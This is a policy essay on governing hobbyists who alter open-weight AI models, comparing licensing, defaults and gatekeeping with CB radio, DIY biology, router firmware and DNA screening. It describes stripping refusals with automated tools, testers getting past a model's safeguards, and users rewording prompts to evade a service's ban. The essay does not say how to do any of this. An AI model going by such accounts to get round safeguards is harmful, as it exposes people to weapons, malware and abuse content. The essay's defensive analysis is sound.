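The exam also makes mentoring easier. Experienced amateurs have long tutored beginners, and a public question pool serves as a syllabus, so beginners know what to study and tutors don't have to design a course.

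Hobbyists can feel strongly about what such an exam should require. The FCC received more than 3,500 comments on dropping the Morse code test in 2006. It received only about 600 when it proposed a general revision of the CB rules in 1974, although CB soon had about twice as many licences as amateur radio has now. Online filing probably explains some of the difference.

Bustamante and colleagues interpret the opposition as concern that the change would make amateur radio less valuable. Some opponents may also have resented newcomers for skipping a test they themselves had worked hard to pass. Anyone who writes an exam for model makers should expect the same kind of argument. For example, a question about a model's internals might keep out people who use an automated tool, but not make anyone's releases safer.

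### Citizens Band radio

In 1958 the FCC created a cheap, short-distance CB service for business and necessary personal messages. People got a licence by filling in a form. A few years later, when there were about 350,000 licensees and 23 channels, Time magazine reported that hobbyists were filling the air day and night with chat that the rules prohibited. A stranger interrupted one conversation on Long Island to tell a woman that she was breaking FCC rules by hogging the channel. She replied that he had broken them too, by not identifying himself. Both knew at least some of the rules, so a lack of knowledge was not the whole problem.

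Monthly applications for Citizens Band licences then rose from 23,000 in January 1973 to 513,000 in January 1976, according to Bradley (1976), in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*. *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that an FCC examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application. A five-year licence cost $4, less than the $5.35 price of a copy of the rules. A year later, the FCC let new users start transmitting as soon as they had mailed the form, according to Quello (1976), in *C B Radio*.

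The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB in the 1975 fiscal year, more than half of its complaints about radio interference. The most common violation it cited was failure to give a call sign, and many operators used names such as "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger" instead. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire. Of those who answered, 62% said half or fewer of their calls got through on the first attempt.

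Many CB users never applied for a licence, and Walker, in *Rebel Convoys*, puts the licensed share at no more than half. The FCC could fine only licensees and usually sent unlicensed violators a warning letter, so licensees faced a greater risk of punishment than unlicensed users. Prosecution was seldom realistic. The Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020) summarises a 1974 Justice Department memo that called the CB rules "virtually unenforceable". Radios were easy to get, violations were hard to detect, and prosecutors and courts regarded the violations as harmless.

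In 1983 the FCC stopped requiring individual CB licences. The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio* reported that even the FCC admitted the licence was worth little compared with what it cost to administer. The U.S. Code's *Licenses* now lets the FCC authorise CB by a general rule.

### Missing exams or too many users?

CB and amateur radio differed in more than the exam, so the comparison can't show what an exam would have done. Much of the congestion on CB came from the number of users. By mid-1975 it had 1.5 million licences and almost 6 million authorised transmitters on 23 channels, so even polite users would have got in each other's way.

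But the trouble on CB began when it had fewer than half as many licensees as amateur radio had in 2022. CB may have been more crowded than those numbers show, since Time reported as many as a dozen radios for each licence and amateurs have far more frequencies. Still, crowding doesn't explain why people used false names or chatted when the rules forbade it.

The ban on chat was part of the problem. Radio amateurs may talk for pleasure, but CB users were supposed to stick to business and necessary personal messages, and many of them plainly wanted a hobby. In 1975 the FCC removed chat from its list of prohibited uses and generally stopped monitoring for it. An exam might have taught CB users about the ban, but it probably would not have persuaded them that the ban was sensible.

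An exam would also have kept numbers down, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. GAO warned that strict licensing would impede many legitimate uses. It suggested distributing free copies of simplified rules, publicizing penalties and making more use of CB clubs' influence. An exam would have done little about people already operating without a license, because those who wouldn't fill in a $4 form were unlikely to study for a test.

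The large number of CB users is therefore the better explanation for the congestion. Anonymity, weak penalties and a rule that users disliked probably explain more of the rule-breaking than ignorance does. Walker adds that users developed their own customs, and he credits these rather than the law with keeping some order.

### Training in DIY biology

Community biology labs train people without a national exam, through safety orientations like the one at BioCurious. Genspace, the first community lab in the United States, recruited a board of outside experts in 2011. According to The Scientist, the board answers safety questions, reviews some projects and helps members use fewer hazardous chemicals. An orientation covers what every member needs to know, and an advisory board can deal with unusual experiments, but neither reaches people who work at home.

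DIYbio.org tried to reach those people with its "Ask a Biosafety Expert" service. Bobe (2013) announced it in *Ask a Biosafety Expert* after more than a year of preparation, with three experts and without knowing how many questions to expect. Anyone could submit a question online. A committee of volunteers, including university biosafety officers, met to discuss it and published an answer. According to DIYbio's *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the Woodrow Wilson Center and the Sloan Foundation helped pay for the service. The next year, *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (Bobe, 2014) offered American labs a poster and a magnet to advertise it.

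The service has since closed. Some questions had been hard to answer because, as DIYbio explained in its closing notice, the experts often knew little about the questioner's workspace, and "context matters a lot". For example, a procedure that is safe in a ventilated lab may be dangerous in a kitchen.

A similar service for hobbyists who modify models would be easier to run, because an adviser can download a published model and repeat the hobbyist's test, while a biosafety officer can't visit every home lab. If a hobbyist asks why an altered model has started repeating medical myths, the adviser can compare it with the original and find out whether compression caused the change. Questions about how people use the model would still be hard to answer.

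### Training can spread dangerous skills

A course that teaches people to work safely may also teach them to do harm. Someone who learns to grow bacteria without contaminating them can use that technique in both good and bad experiments. This objection is stronger for biology than for model modification, because a community lab teaches the manual skill that the novices in the 2026 trial may have lacked even with AI advice.

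Biology labs can reduce the risk of training someone with bad intentions by teaching with harmless organisms and having members work together. Other members might then notice odd questions. That protection ends when the person goes home, but banning courses wouldn't remove the same techniques from universities and textbooks.

A course on modifying models can leave out how to remove refusals. Makers already have automated tools for that, so teaching it would add risk without helping them behave better. They need to know how to test and label the modified model. Test results can still help criminals, for example by showing which altered model gives the best answers about malware. The course could avoid this by testing accuracy and responses to messages from people in distress, and by leaving tests of dangerous abilities to specialists.

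Training could also make removal seem respectable. A maker who earns a certificate might then advertise a model as "responsibly uncensored", and users might assume the model is safe. The certificate should therefore refer to the maker's training and never to a particular model.

### Should modifying a model require a licence?

The case for a licence has become stronger as changing a model's behavior has become easier. A few years ago, makers had to learn something about a model's internals first, which served as a crude entry test. Now a person can publish an altered model without knowing that its accuracy may have fallen. Requiring an exam for a licence could ensure that makers learn some of this again. The licence could also link each release to an identifiable person, and an authority could revoke it.

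Volunteers could test all the known makers of modified models, since there are only about a thousand. By comparison, hundreds of thousands of people applied for CB licences each month. As in amateur radio, the volunteers could require a harder test for wider privileges, so that someone who alters a small model for fiction faces less scrutiny than someone who alters a model that can build cyberattacks.

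The main objection to licensing is that the authority would have nothing scarce to withhold. Someone who has downloaded the weights and a removal tool can use both without permission or an internet connection. Unlike an unlicensed radio operator, they do not need anyone to answer them, so losing a licence would not change what they could do at home.

The history of CB radio suggests that careful makers would take the exam and put their names on their work, while careless ones would carry on anonymously. If the authority could punish only the people it could identify, the licence would burden careful makers most, although they need it least. The exam would also not screen out people with bad intentions, because a competent fraudster could pass it.

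A licensing scheme would also have to define modification. People change weights to teach a model a minority language or make it better at summarising medical notes. Requiring a licence for all changes would burden many harmless projects, much as GAO feared that strict licensing would burden legitimate CB users. If only removing refusals required a licence, the scheme would need a test for whether a model had lost them, and ordinary adaptation can weaken refusals by accident.

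Driving licences are useful even though some people drive without one, because police can stop drivers and other people can see the car. An authority has no similar way to detect private modification of a model, so a licence to modify would be unenforceable. A licence to publish altered models would be easier to enforce, since publication is visible, but makers could move to a host in another country. For the smaller models that most hobbyists alter, the burden of a licence to modify would outweigh its benefits. For the most capable models the possible harm is greater, but an unenforceable licence would do little to prevent it.

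### A voluntary course

A voluntary course could keep some of the exam's benefits without claiming to control what people do in private. It should be short enough to finish in an evening, and it should be free, because CB users had little reason to read the rules when they cost more than the licence.

Most of the course could be a single exercise. The maker would take a small model and an altered copy, compress both in the same way, and run one accuracy test on both. They would send both models a few messages from an imaginary person in distress and compare the replies. Finally, they would write the label for the altered copy, naming the original model, the change and any bad results. A maker who had done this once could reuse the procedure for every later release.

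A short quiz could cover what the exercise leaves out, such as how to check that a download is genuine and what to do when someone reports a dangerous fault. The organisers could publish all the questions, as amateur radio does. But an unsupervised online quiz proves little, because any good language model can answer it. The exercise is harder to fake if an experienced maker, acting as mentor, looks at the results and asks the newcomer about them in a brief call. The newcomer could use a pseudonym, since the mentor needs to recognise the account but not know their legal name.

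A second stage, equivalent to amateur radio's General exam, could add a review before release for people who want to publish altered versions of the most capable open-weight models. A mentor might ask whether the maker could give the model to a few security testers instead of releasing it publicly. The review has to come first because a maker can't take back a published model, whereas a Technician who uses a General frequency can stop when someone objects.

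Several organisations could make the course a condition of something:

- A host could require it before listing a maker's altered models in search results, or before offering free compression.
- The largest redistributor, which accepts requests from the public, could put trained makers' models first.
- A local runner could require it for altered models in its own library.
- A forum could show a badge beside the names of people who have finished.

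The local runner's condition might affect users the most, because being listed in Ollama's library seems to get a model into many applications. The forum's badge would be the easiest to introduce, but it would matter only to makers who care about their standing on the forum. A host's condition would cover the most makers. It should offer some advantage to those who take part, because a requirement that only slows down honest makers would encourage them to describe altered models as ordinary ones.

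A host could also test whether the course works by inviting a random half of new makers to take it, then comparing the two groups' labels and the number of faults that users report over the next six months. The host should include every maker it invited in the invited group's results, even those who never finish, because people who complete a voluntary course were probably more careful to begin with. Timing can also distort this kind of measurement. When the FCC checked its CB enforcement teams, it compared violations before and after each team's visit, but often took the second reading on a Sunday evening, when people used their radios differently.

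## Defaults built into tools, kits and models

A default, such as the order in which a local runner lists its models, reaches everyone who uses the tool, including people who haven't taken a course. It has much less effect on someone determined to get around it, who will look for the setting and change it.

The difficulty of changing a default matters as much as the default itself. A user can clear a checkbox in a second but needs skill and tools to alter the circuits in a radio.

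### Amplifiers and Citizens Band

The FCC struggled to police millions of CB transmitters, but far fewer companies made the equipment. One source of trouble was the external amplifier, a separate box that can boost a CB radio's signal well above the legal power. Under a rule that dates from 1975, nobody may make, import or sell an amplifier that works below 144 megahertz unless the FCC has certified it. Under the current text, in eCFR's *External radio frequency power amplifiers*, the amplifier must not boost signals between 26 and 28 megahertz, the range that contains the CB channels, or be capable of "easy modification" to do so.

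The FCC must refuse to certify an amplifier that is easy to convert for CB use, according to FindLaw's *Standards for certification of external RF power amplifiers*. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could block the CB range with a single wire that customers could find and cut.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification of external RF power amplifiers* lets licensed amateurs build or modify an amplifier for an amateur station without certification. An older edition of that section, published by the government's printing office (GPO, 2015), also exempted amplifiers that amateurs had bought for their own stations before April 28, 1978. Stricter rules for new products don't change the equipment people already have at home or the models they have already downloaded.

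The exemption for amateurs makes sense because they have passed an exam on the rules and the FCC knows where to find them. Nobody licenses model makers, so a tool can't easily give qualified people a looser default than it gives strangers.

Refusals in an open-weight model would fail the FCC's test for amplifiers because free tools make them easy to remove. To pass, a developer would have to build the protection more deeply into the model.

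### The router dispute

Software controls the frequency and power of the radio in a home Wi-Fi router. Some hobbyists replace the manufacturer's software with free alternatives such as DD-WRT. They may want security fixes that the manufacturer never issued, or to link the routers in a neighbourhood into one network. Replacement software can also let a router transmit on the wrong frequencies or with too much power.

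In March 2015 the FCC published guidance to prevent this kind of interference. In it, the FCC asked manufacturers how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". Firmware is the software built into a device. According to EFF, a digital-rights organisation, hobbyists feared that manufacturers would respond by blocking all outside software. More than 1,000 people sent comments to the FCC through EFF's website. That November the FCC revised the question and explained that it meant only changes that would make a device break the radio rules.

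One manufacturer gave a narrow answer to the original question. It said in a *Software Security Description* filed with the FCC that it wrote the radio settings into memory at the factory and that nobody could rewrite them afterwards.

TP-Link had sold routers in the United States that could exceed American power limits if users set them to a different country. According to CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi gear with changeable country code draws $200,000 penalty and more* (2016), the company fixed this by blocking all changes to the software, including ones that would have made the router more secure. Its competitor Linksys worked with the hobbyists instead.

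In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 over the power setting and to help outside developers make software for its routers. According to Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation*, the FCC's position was that manufacturers must protect the radio settings but users may otherwise customise their routers.

This didn't fully restore what hobbyists had before. TP-Link said outside developers would have to show that their software gave no access to frequency or power settings, which a volunteer may not have the time or equipment to do. EFF pointed out that if manufacturers lock the part of the software that runs the radio, owners never fully control the device.

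Makers of AI tools could repeat TP-Link's mistake. A local runner might refuse to load any model that a known developer hasn't signed. That would block altered models, including one that someone had adapted to a minority language. A narrow lock is harder to design for a language model than for a router, because a router has a few settings that cause interference, while a model has no single setting for dangerous answers. A standard for these tools should at least describe the behavior to prevent, rather than name a whole category of software as the FCC's question did.

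### Gene-editing kits and California's notice

Biology kits have a default too, the organism in the box. The kits that Zayner's company, The Odin, sold to beginners used low-hazard bacteria and yeast. Another company, Amino Labs, sells classroom sets to schools (Ikemoto, 2017, *DIY Bio*). A pupil who follows the instructions works with the microbe supplied and doesn't need to know how biologists rank hazards. Someone who wanted a dangerous microbe would have to get it elsewhere and learn to grow it, so this default is much harder to override than a software setting.

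A 2019 California law requires anyone who sells a gene therapy kit in the state to say on their website, before the sale, that it "is not for self-administration" (California Legislature, *Gene therapy kits*, 2019). The package must carry the same notice. The bill passed unanimously, and its sponsor, Senator Ling Ling Chang, said she wanted to prevent mishaps by amateurs, according to Technology Networks' *First CRISPR Law*. The law took effect on January 1, 2020, and is still in the California Business and Professions Code (2019).

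The law may apply to hardly any products. It defines gene therapy as giving someone genetic material, or altering living cells, "for therapeutic use", and it covers a kit only if the seller intends it for gene therapy experiments. *New law requires not for humans label added to DIY CRISPR kits* (2019) reports that when a journalist asked Chang for an example, she sent a link to one of The Odin's kits, which edits bacteria. It also reports that no kits for editing human DNA existed at the time, though the legislature had found that companies marketed kits for people to use on themselves. Any company that did could comply by adding a sentence without changing the contents, and the law sets no penalty of its own.

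Zayner thought the law was aimed at her. But a label would not have stopped her from injecting herself in 2017, since she knew what she was doing. A label might stop a customer who had watched the video and assumed the kit was for the same purpose.

The risk of being sued gives sellers another reason to supply harmless materials. In *Regulating genetic biohacking*, Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019) wrote that a person injured while using a kit could probably sue the seller. They also warned regulators against aiming for perfect compliance, because the effort would slow new technology and use up scarce enforcement staff. If they are right, a default that takes little effort to provide can be worth having even though a few people will ignore it.

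### Testing a modified version before release

The developer of an open-weight model sets the first default and can't change it in copies that people have already downloaded. Before release, the developer can make a deliberately dangerous version in private and test it to find out what others might turn the model into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. OpenAI ran four evaluations from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on the model before and after that training. It also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

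The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The DeepSeek and Moonshot models did about as well. The best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

OpenAI did not give its competitors' models the same dangerous training, although anyone else could. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to the risk, which is safer than understating it. A more serious weakness of comparing a model with existing ones is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one if each developer checks only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last.

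*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer publish a model's weights without restrictions only if the risk is acceptable for likely modified versions as well as the original. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. This standard is sensible because a professional team can modify a model once and publish the result for everyone.

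The framework cites GLM-5.3's own release as an example. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it more widely online, and published the weights last. The delay may have helped defenders prepare, but the safeguards were still weak, and Fasano and colleagues got past them in most of their simulated tests. Z.ai has an interest in how people judge its release.

Few developers have reported testing deliberately modified versions of their models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had done so. Tse and colleagues suggest the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed ones and a lighter check for those well behind, which would include most of the models that hobbyists alter.

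Developers could make these tests more useful to hobbyists with little extra work. A developer that has already made a copy of its model that doesn't refuse requests could also measure whether the copy is less accurate and whether it still tells a distressed person to seek help. It could publish the results without releasing the copy, so that hobbyists would know which side effects to look for.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

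Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model doesn't learn the information and can't provide it. Removing the documents comes closer to the FCC's standard for amplifiers than refusals do.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from all the text and others from filtered versions. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological weapons. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept about half of them. This two-step method used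 less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. Someone could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a second version that hid the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

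It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They still lacked most of it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as much training as protections added after the original training could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best alternative protections.

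Hobbyists often retrain models for innocent reasons, and Tse and colleagues note that ordinary retraining can unintentionally weaken refusals. Filtering seems much less likely to fail in this way. It should also let a hobbyist remove a model's refusals to write crime fiction without producing a model that can advise on biological weapons. This last point is an inference, because the models in the experiment had not been trained to refuse requests.

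A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. The researchers reply that someone with that tool could read the information directly, though a model might still explain it.

Filtering training data works on knowledge but apparently not on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in only a small number of documents, to explain a laboratory technique, but needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. If so, filtering won't stop a model from writing a scam message or praising someone's plan to make a bomb. It would probably also work poorly against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

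The experiment used models that were small and weak by current standards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models, but the largest had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than leading open-weight models have. Those leading models might still infer missing facts from the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very much for someone who already has the equipment. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the set they used had cost its creators more than $200,000.

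Some developers of biological models, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins.

Filtering strengthens one of Weidmann's objections. If a few companies decide what a model may say, a hobbyist can remove the refusals, but nobody can easily restore knowledge that a company left out. A vaccine researcher could lose useful information and have no way of finding out. Developers should therefore publish which subjects they filtered out and roughly how much text they removed. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details.

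### Modification tools

Users of modification tools often make no choices of their own, so the developer's defaults determine the result. Michigan Public reports that one tool needs only two lines of instructions and can finish within minutes. A single tool accounted for more than half of the new originals in early 2026, so its developer could change what most new releases look like by changing the defaults.

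The most useful default would be an automatic label naming the original model and the changes made to it. The software that modifies a model already has this information, so it could write the label on the model's page and inside its file. Compression software could then copy the label into smaller versions of the model. The findings of Laufer and colleagues suggest that a label only on the page would probably get lost when the model is repackaged. They also found templates in much of the documentation, which suggests that many people will keep text that a tool has written for them. Anyone who didn't want the label could delete it quickly.

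The tool could also run the tests in the draft code for makers and add the results to the label. Users may skip a test that takes longer than the modification, so the tool could deliver the finished model first and run the test afterwards.

No tool can yet reliably keep a model's warnings, so a "keep warnings" setting that is on by default would overstate what the tool can do. For now, the tool should report how many warnings disappeared.

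Tool developers may not want any of this, and if a tool's code is public, anyone can release a copy without the label. But developers should find a label easier to accept than a default that preserved caution, because a label restricts nothing.

### Local runners and applications

The company or volunteers behind a local runner decide which models its users see first. They could list unmodified models at the top of the catalog and show a short note before anyone downloads an altered one. A user who wanted the altered model would have to scroll down or click once more.

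The evidence that this would work is indirect. Inclusion in Ollama's library seems to have put one family of altered models into many applications, but that doesn't show how much the order of a list matters. A runner's developers could test this by showing the list in two different orders to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they download.

The runner could also come with a content filter switched on, usually a small second model that checks requests and answers for dangerous material. Users can easily disable these filters, but Tse and colleagues still recommend them because they can prevent accidental misuse and discourage people with little skill, and they give programmers something to build on. This is reasonable, but they don't report how many people leave such a filter on.

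A filter has drawbacks that a list does not. It takes up memory, which is scarce on a laptop that can barely hold the main model. It would have to run on the user's machine and keep no records to preserve the privacy that attracts many people to local models. If it interrupted novelists and nurses too often, they would turn it off and probably never turn it on again. It should therefore cover a few serious dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leave fiction and ordinary medical questions alone.

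Someone who chose an altered model to avoid refusals will switch the filter off at once. The filter could help only people who never made that choice, such as a student whose homework program uses an altered model.

The programmer who builds an application around a model sets the last default, which is often the hardest one for users to change. A person who talks to a model through a messaging bot can't select another model and may not know which one is answering. The programmer can usually switch models by editing a line or two. Programmers tend to copy examples, so the examples in the instructions for local runners and other tools should use unmodified models. The application should also display the model's name and whether someone has altered it.

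An application can include some safeguards that don't depend on the model. For example, a companion program could keep a link to a crisis line on the screen. The link would remain even if the model no longer gave its own warnings, but it wouldn't change in response to what the user had just written.

These defaults don't affect an application built for fraud, because its programmer is determined to get around them. Improvements also spread slowly. A runner can add a filter in its next version, but people who don't update won't get it, and a safer model reaches an application only if the programmer adopts it.

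### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people use a local runner with a content filter switched on. Of these, 980 are careless, meaning they intend no harm but might act on a dangerous answer, and 20 are determined to misuse the model. Assume the filter catches 60% of dangerous answers when it is on. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Careless users | Determined users |
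|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 980 | 20 |
| Share who keep the filter on | 90% | 5% |
| People who keep the filter on | 882 | 1 |
| Harmful incidents in a year with no filter | 98 | 20 |
| Incidents the filter prevents | about 53 | fewer than 1 |

The share of incidents prevented is the share of people who keep the filter multiplied by the share of dangerous answers it catches. That is 54% for careless users (90% × 60%) and 3% for determined users (5% × 60%). A company could truthfully report that 88% of its users kept the filter on even though 19 of its 20 determined users had turned it off.

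A stricter filter can prevent fewer incidents. If it caught 80% of dangerous answers but was so annoying that only half of the careless users kept it, it would prevent about 39 of their 98 incidents, compared with 53 for the milder filter.

The result also depends on how serious the incidents are. If each deliberate misuse did 100 times as much damage as an accident, the milder filter would prevent only about 5% of the total damage. It might still be worth having, since it would prevent more than half of the accidents with few drawbacks. But for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, the runner's settings would matter much less than what the developer tested and left out before release, because the 20 determined users can't undo those decisions by changing a setting.

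## Hosts and suppliers as gatekeepers

Hosts and suppliers control things that hobbyists want, so they can refuse to keep a file online or fill an order. A user can switch off a content filter but can't override these refusals. Refusals are more effective when gatekeepers have enough information before they decide, and when the person refused can't get the same thing elsewhere.

A company that makes DNA to order sees the sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address before it decides whether to ship. A model host sees a file and a description, often after the file is already public, and learns little about the people who download it.

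### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from synthesis companies, which make it to a specified sequence. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening was voluntary in the United States for years. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money.

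The security nonprofit NTI describes a new US policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* People with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rules cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own lab and must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

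Specialists welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but pointed to gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises their reactions, as reported by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that someone could get around the length limit by splitting an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover synthesizers already in use, and that many ways of altering an organism don't require DNA made from scratch.

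Screening works best against a person who sends a recognisable sequence to a careful company. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are goals, not measurements, but they suggest that screening is still patchy.

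The policy does not bind community labs or individuals who receive no federal money, although two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Some of these amateurs will face the checks anyway, because a supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. A community lab with business premises and a safety committee can answer a supplier's questions more easily than a person working in an apartment, and some suppliers won't ship to homes at all. Refusal can push an amateur toward a shared lab, where other people can see the work, but it also shuts out anyone who can't afford the membership fee. Zayner made the same complaint about kitchen safety rules. Monrad and colleagues therefore want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

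They also want suppliers to reveal so little that a criminal can't tell which ones would let an order through. A criminal who has to guess risks being reported to the FBI with each attempt. Someone looking for an altered AI model takes no such risk, because a search shows what is available.

A customer whose DNA order is refused can still try a supplier in another country. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. Hobbyists download altered models for free, so no large group of buyers can put similar pressure on every model host.

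### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The policy also forbids content that attempts to spread or generate malicious code.

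Whether a model breaks the rules depends mainly on the word "designed". A model that someone trained or advertised for breaking into networks does break them. A model that merely no longer refuses requests might help with the same break-in, but its maker may have wanted it for horror stories. Stokel-Walker also makes this distinction, whereas Lin and colleagues treat uploading either kind as a violation. The wording fits Stokel-Walker's reading better. The ban on generating malicious code is worded loosely enough to cover any model that writes malware on request, but that would include some unaltered models.

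Another clause depends on foreseeable use rather than purpose, requiring uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The index in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* links this duty to Australian users. A maker in Australia who removed all of a model's refusals and did no testing might well be in breach.

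Hugging Face has not explained how it applies these rules. In October 2026, it took down the altered GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber work but left up other makers' models with similar advertising and the same maker's version with a milder title. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

One possible reason is that users reported only that model. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face does not look for altered models itself and acts only after a user complains. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a complaint about a model opens a public discussion. This works well for a wrong label, which the maker can correct on the spot, but less well for an attack tool, because the person complaining has to do so in front of the people who like it. Hugging Face chose this approach deliberately, saying in *Announcing our new Community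 Policy* (2023) that it preferred users and makers to settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

Lin and colleagues found Hugging Face's audience warning on 1,916 of the 11,598 altered models they identified, or 16.52%. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the warning as a tag that anyone can propose and the model's owner can accept, meant to spare visitors violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. Lin and colleagues were therefore probably wrong to take it as a sign that Hugging Face had judged those models to violate its policy. The percentage may reflect makers' habits more than the host's decisions.

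The warning is a pop-up. A visitor can dismiss it with one click or turn off all such warnings in the settings. ConductAtlas notes that the pop-up does not verify anyone's age.

Stokel-Walker thinks Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes these decisions more important. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run models, so it gains when more people run them. It also has more money for reviewers and a bigger reputation to protect than Hugging Face had. These interests conflict, and it is too early to know which will matter more.

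### GitHub, Ollama and paid services

GitHub hosts the code of many applications built on altered models. It prohibits AI projects that are for, or that promote, sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or nonconsensual explicit images of people. It looks at how a project is configured and marketed, so a programmer can break the rule through advertising alone.

GitHub has a separate, more lenient policy for hacking tools. It allows code with both good and bad uses, assumes that people who post it mean well, and restricts it only in "rare cases of very widespread abuse". Defenders study the same software that attackers use, which is a good reason for leniency. But GitHub would struggle to notice widespread abuse of a program that runs privately on people's own machines.

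Ollama acts as a gatekeeper mainly by choosing what goes into its library. The November malware case shows that removing a model from one site doesn't automatically remove it from another. Hugging Face disabled the five models that hid malicious code or instructions, but Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a copy of one was still available on Ollama. His article appeared a day after the researcher's findings, which left little time to react. The two companies could close such gaps faster by sharing the checksums of files they remove, although this would catch only exact copies.

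Paid services have much more control than either, because they run the model themselves, as developers of closed models do. One company described by 10a Labs offers 144 models, both altered and ordinary. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an altered general model and $0.50 for a role-playing model. Programmers had built the company's service or its altered model into 77 GitHub projects, at least one of which imitated a well-known criminal chatbot. The company could cut off projects that used its servers, but not those that ran a downloaded copy of the model.

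Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran altered models. About a third sold credits, slightly more sold subscriptions, and the rest were free. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged up to $99.99 a month. It banned prompts involving child sexual abuse and began deleting them, but some users reworded their prompts to get around the ban.

A service that sees everything will still miss some abuse, but it can make distinctions that a host can't, such as helping a novelist with a murder scene and refusing the same customer's request for ransomware. So it is fair to expect more from companies that sell access than from sites that store files. A company that leaves all restrictions to its customers gives up the main safety advantage of running the model itself.

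### A graded policy for hosts

Hugging Face already has some intermediate options. Its 2023 newsletter listed four possible responses to a model that users flag as high-risk: make it less visible, ask the owner to control access, ask the owner to make it private, or disable it. It did not explain how staff should choose among them. The table suggests a test for each step of a similar policy.

| Step | When the host should use it | Likely errors |
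|---|---|---|
| Label | The model answers many more harmful requests than its original | Misses makers who hide the original; alarms users of a model that changed only slightly |
| Age or terms gate | The model produces sexual or graphic material, or no longer directs people in distress to help | Children click through; adults stop reading the terms |
| Removal from search | The maker refuses an accurate label, or the model does clearly worse than its original on an accuracy test | Fewer people find and report faults; one poor test hides a good model |
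| Identity check | Specialists have shown that the original can carry out serious attacks, and the altered copy will do so on request | Turns away self-taught defenders; one approved user can repost the files |
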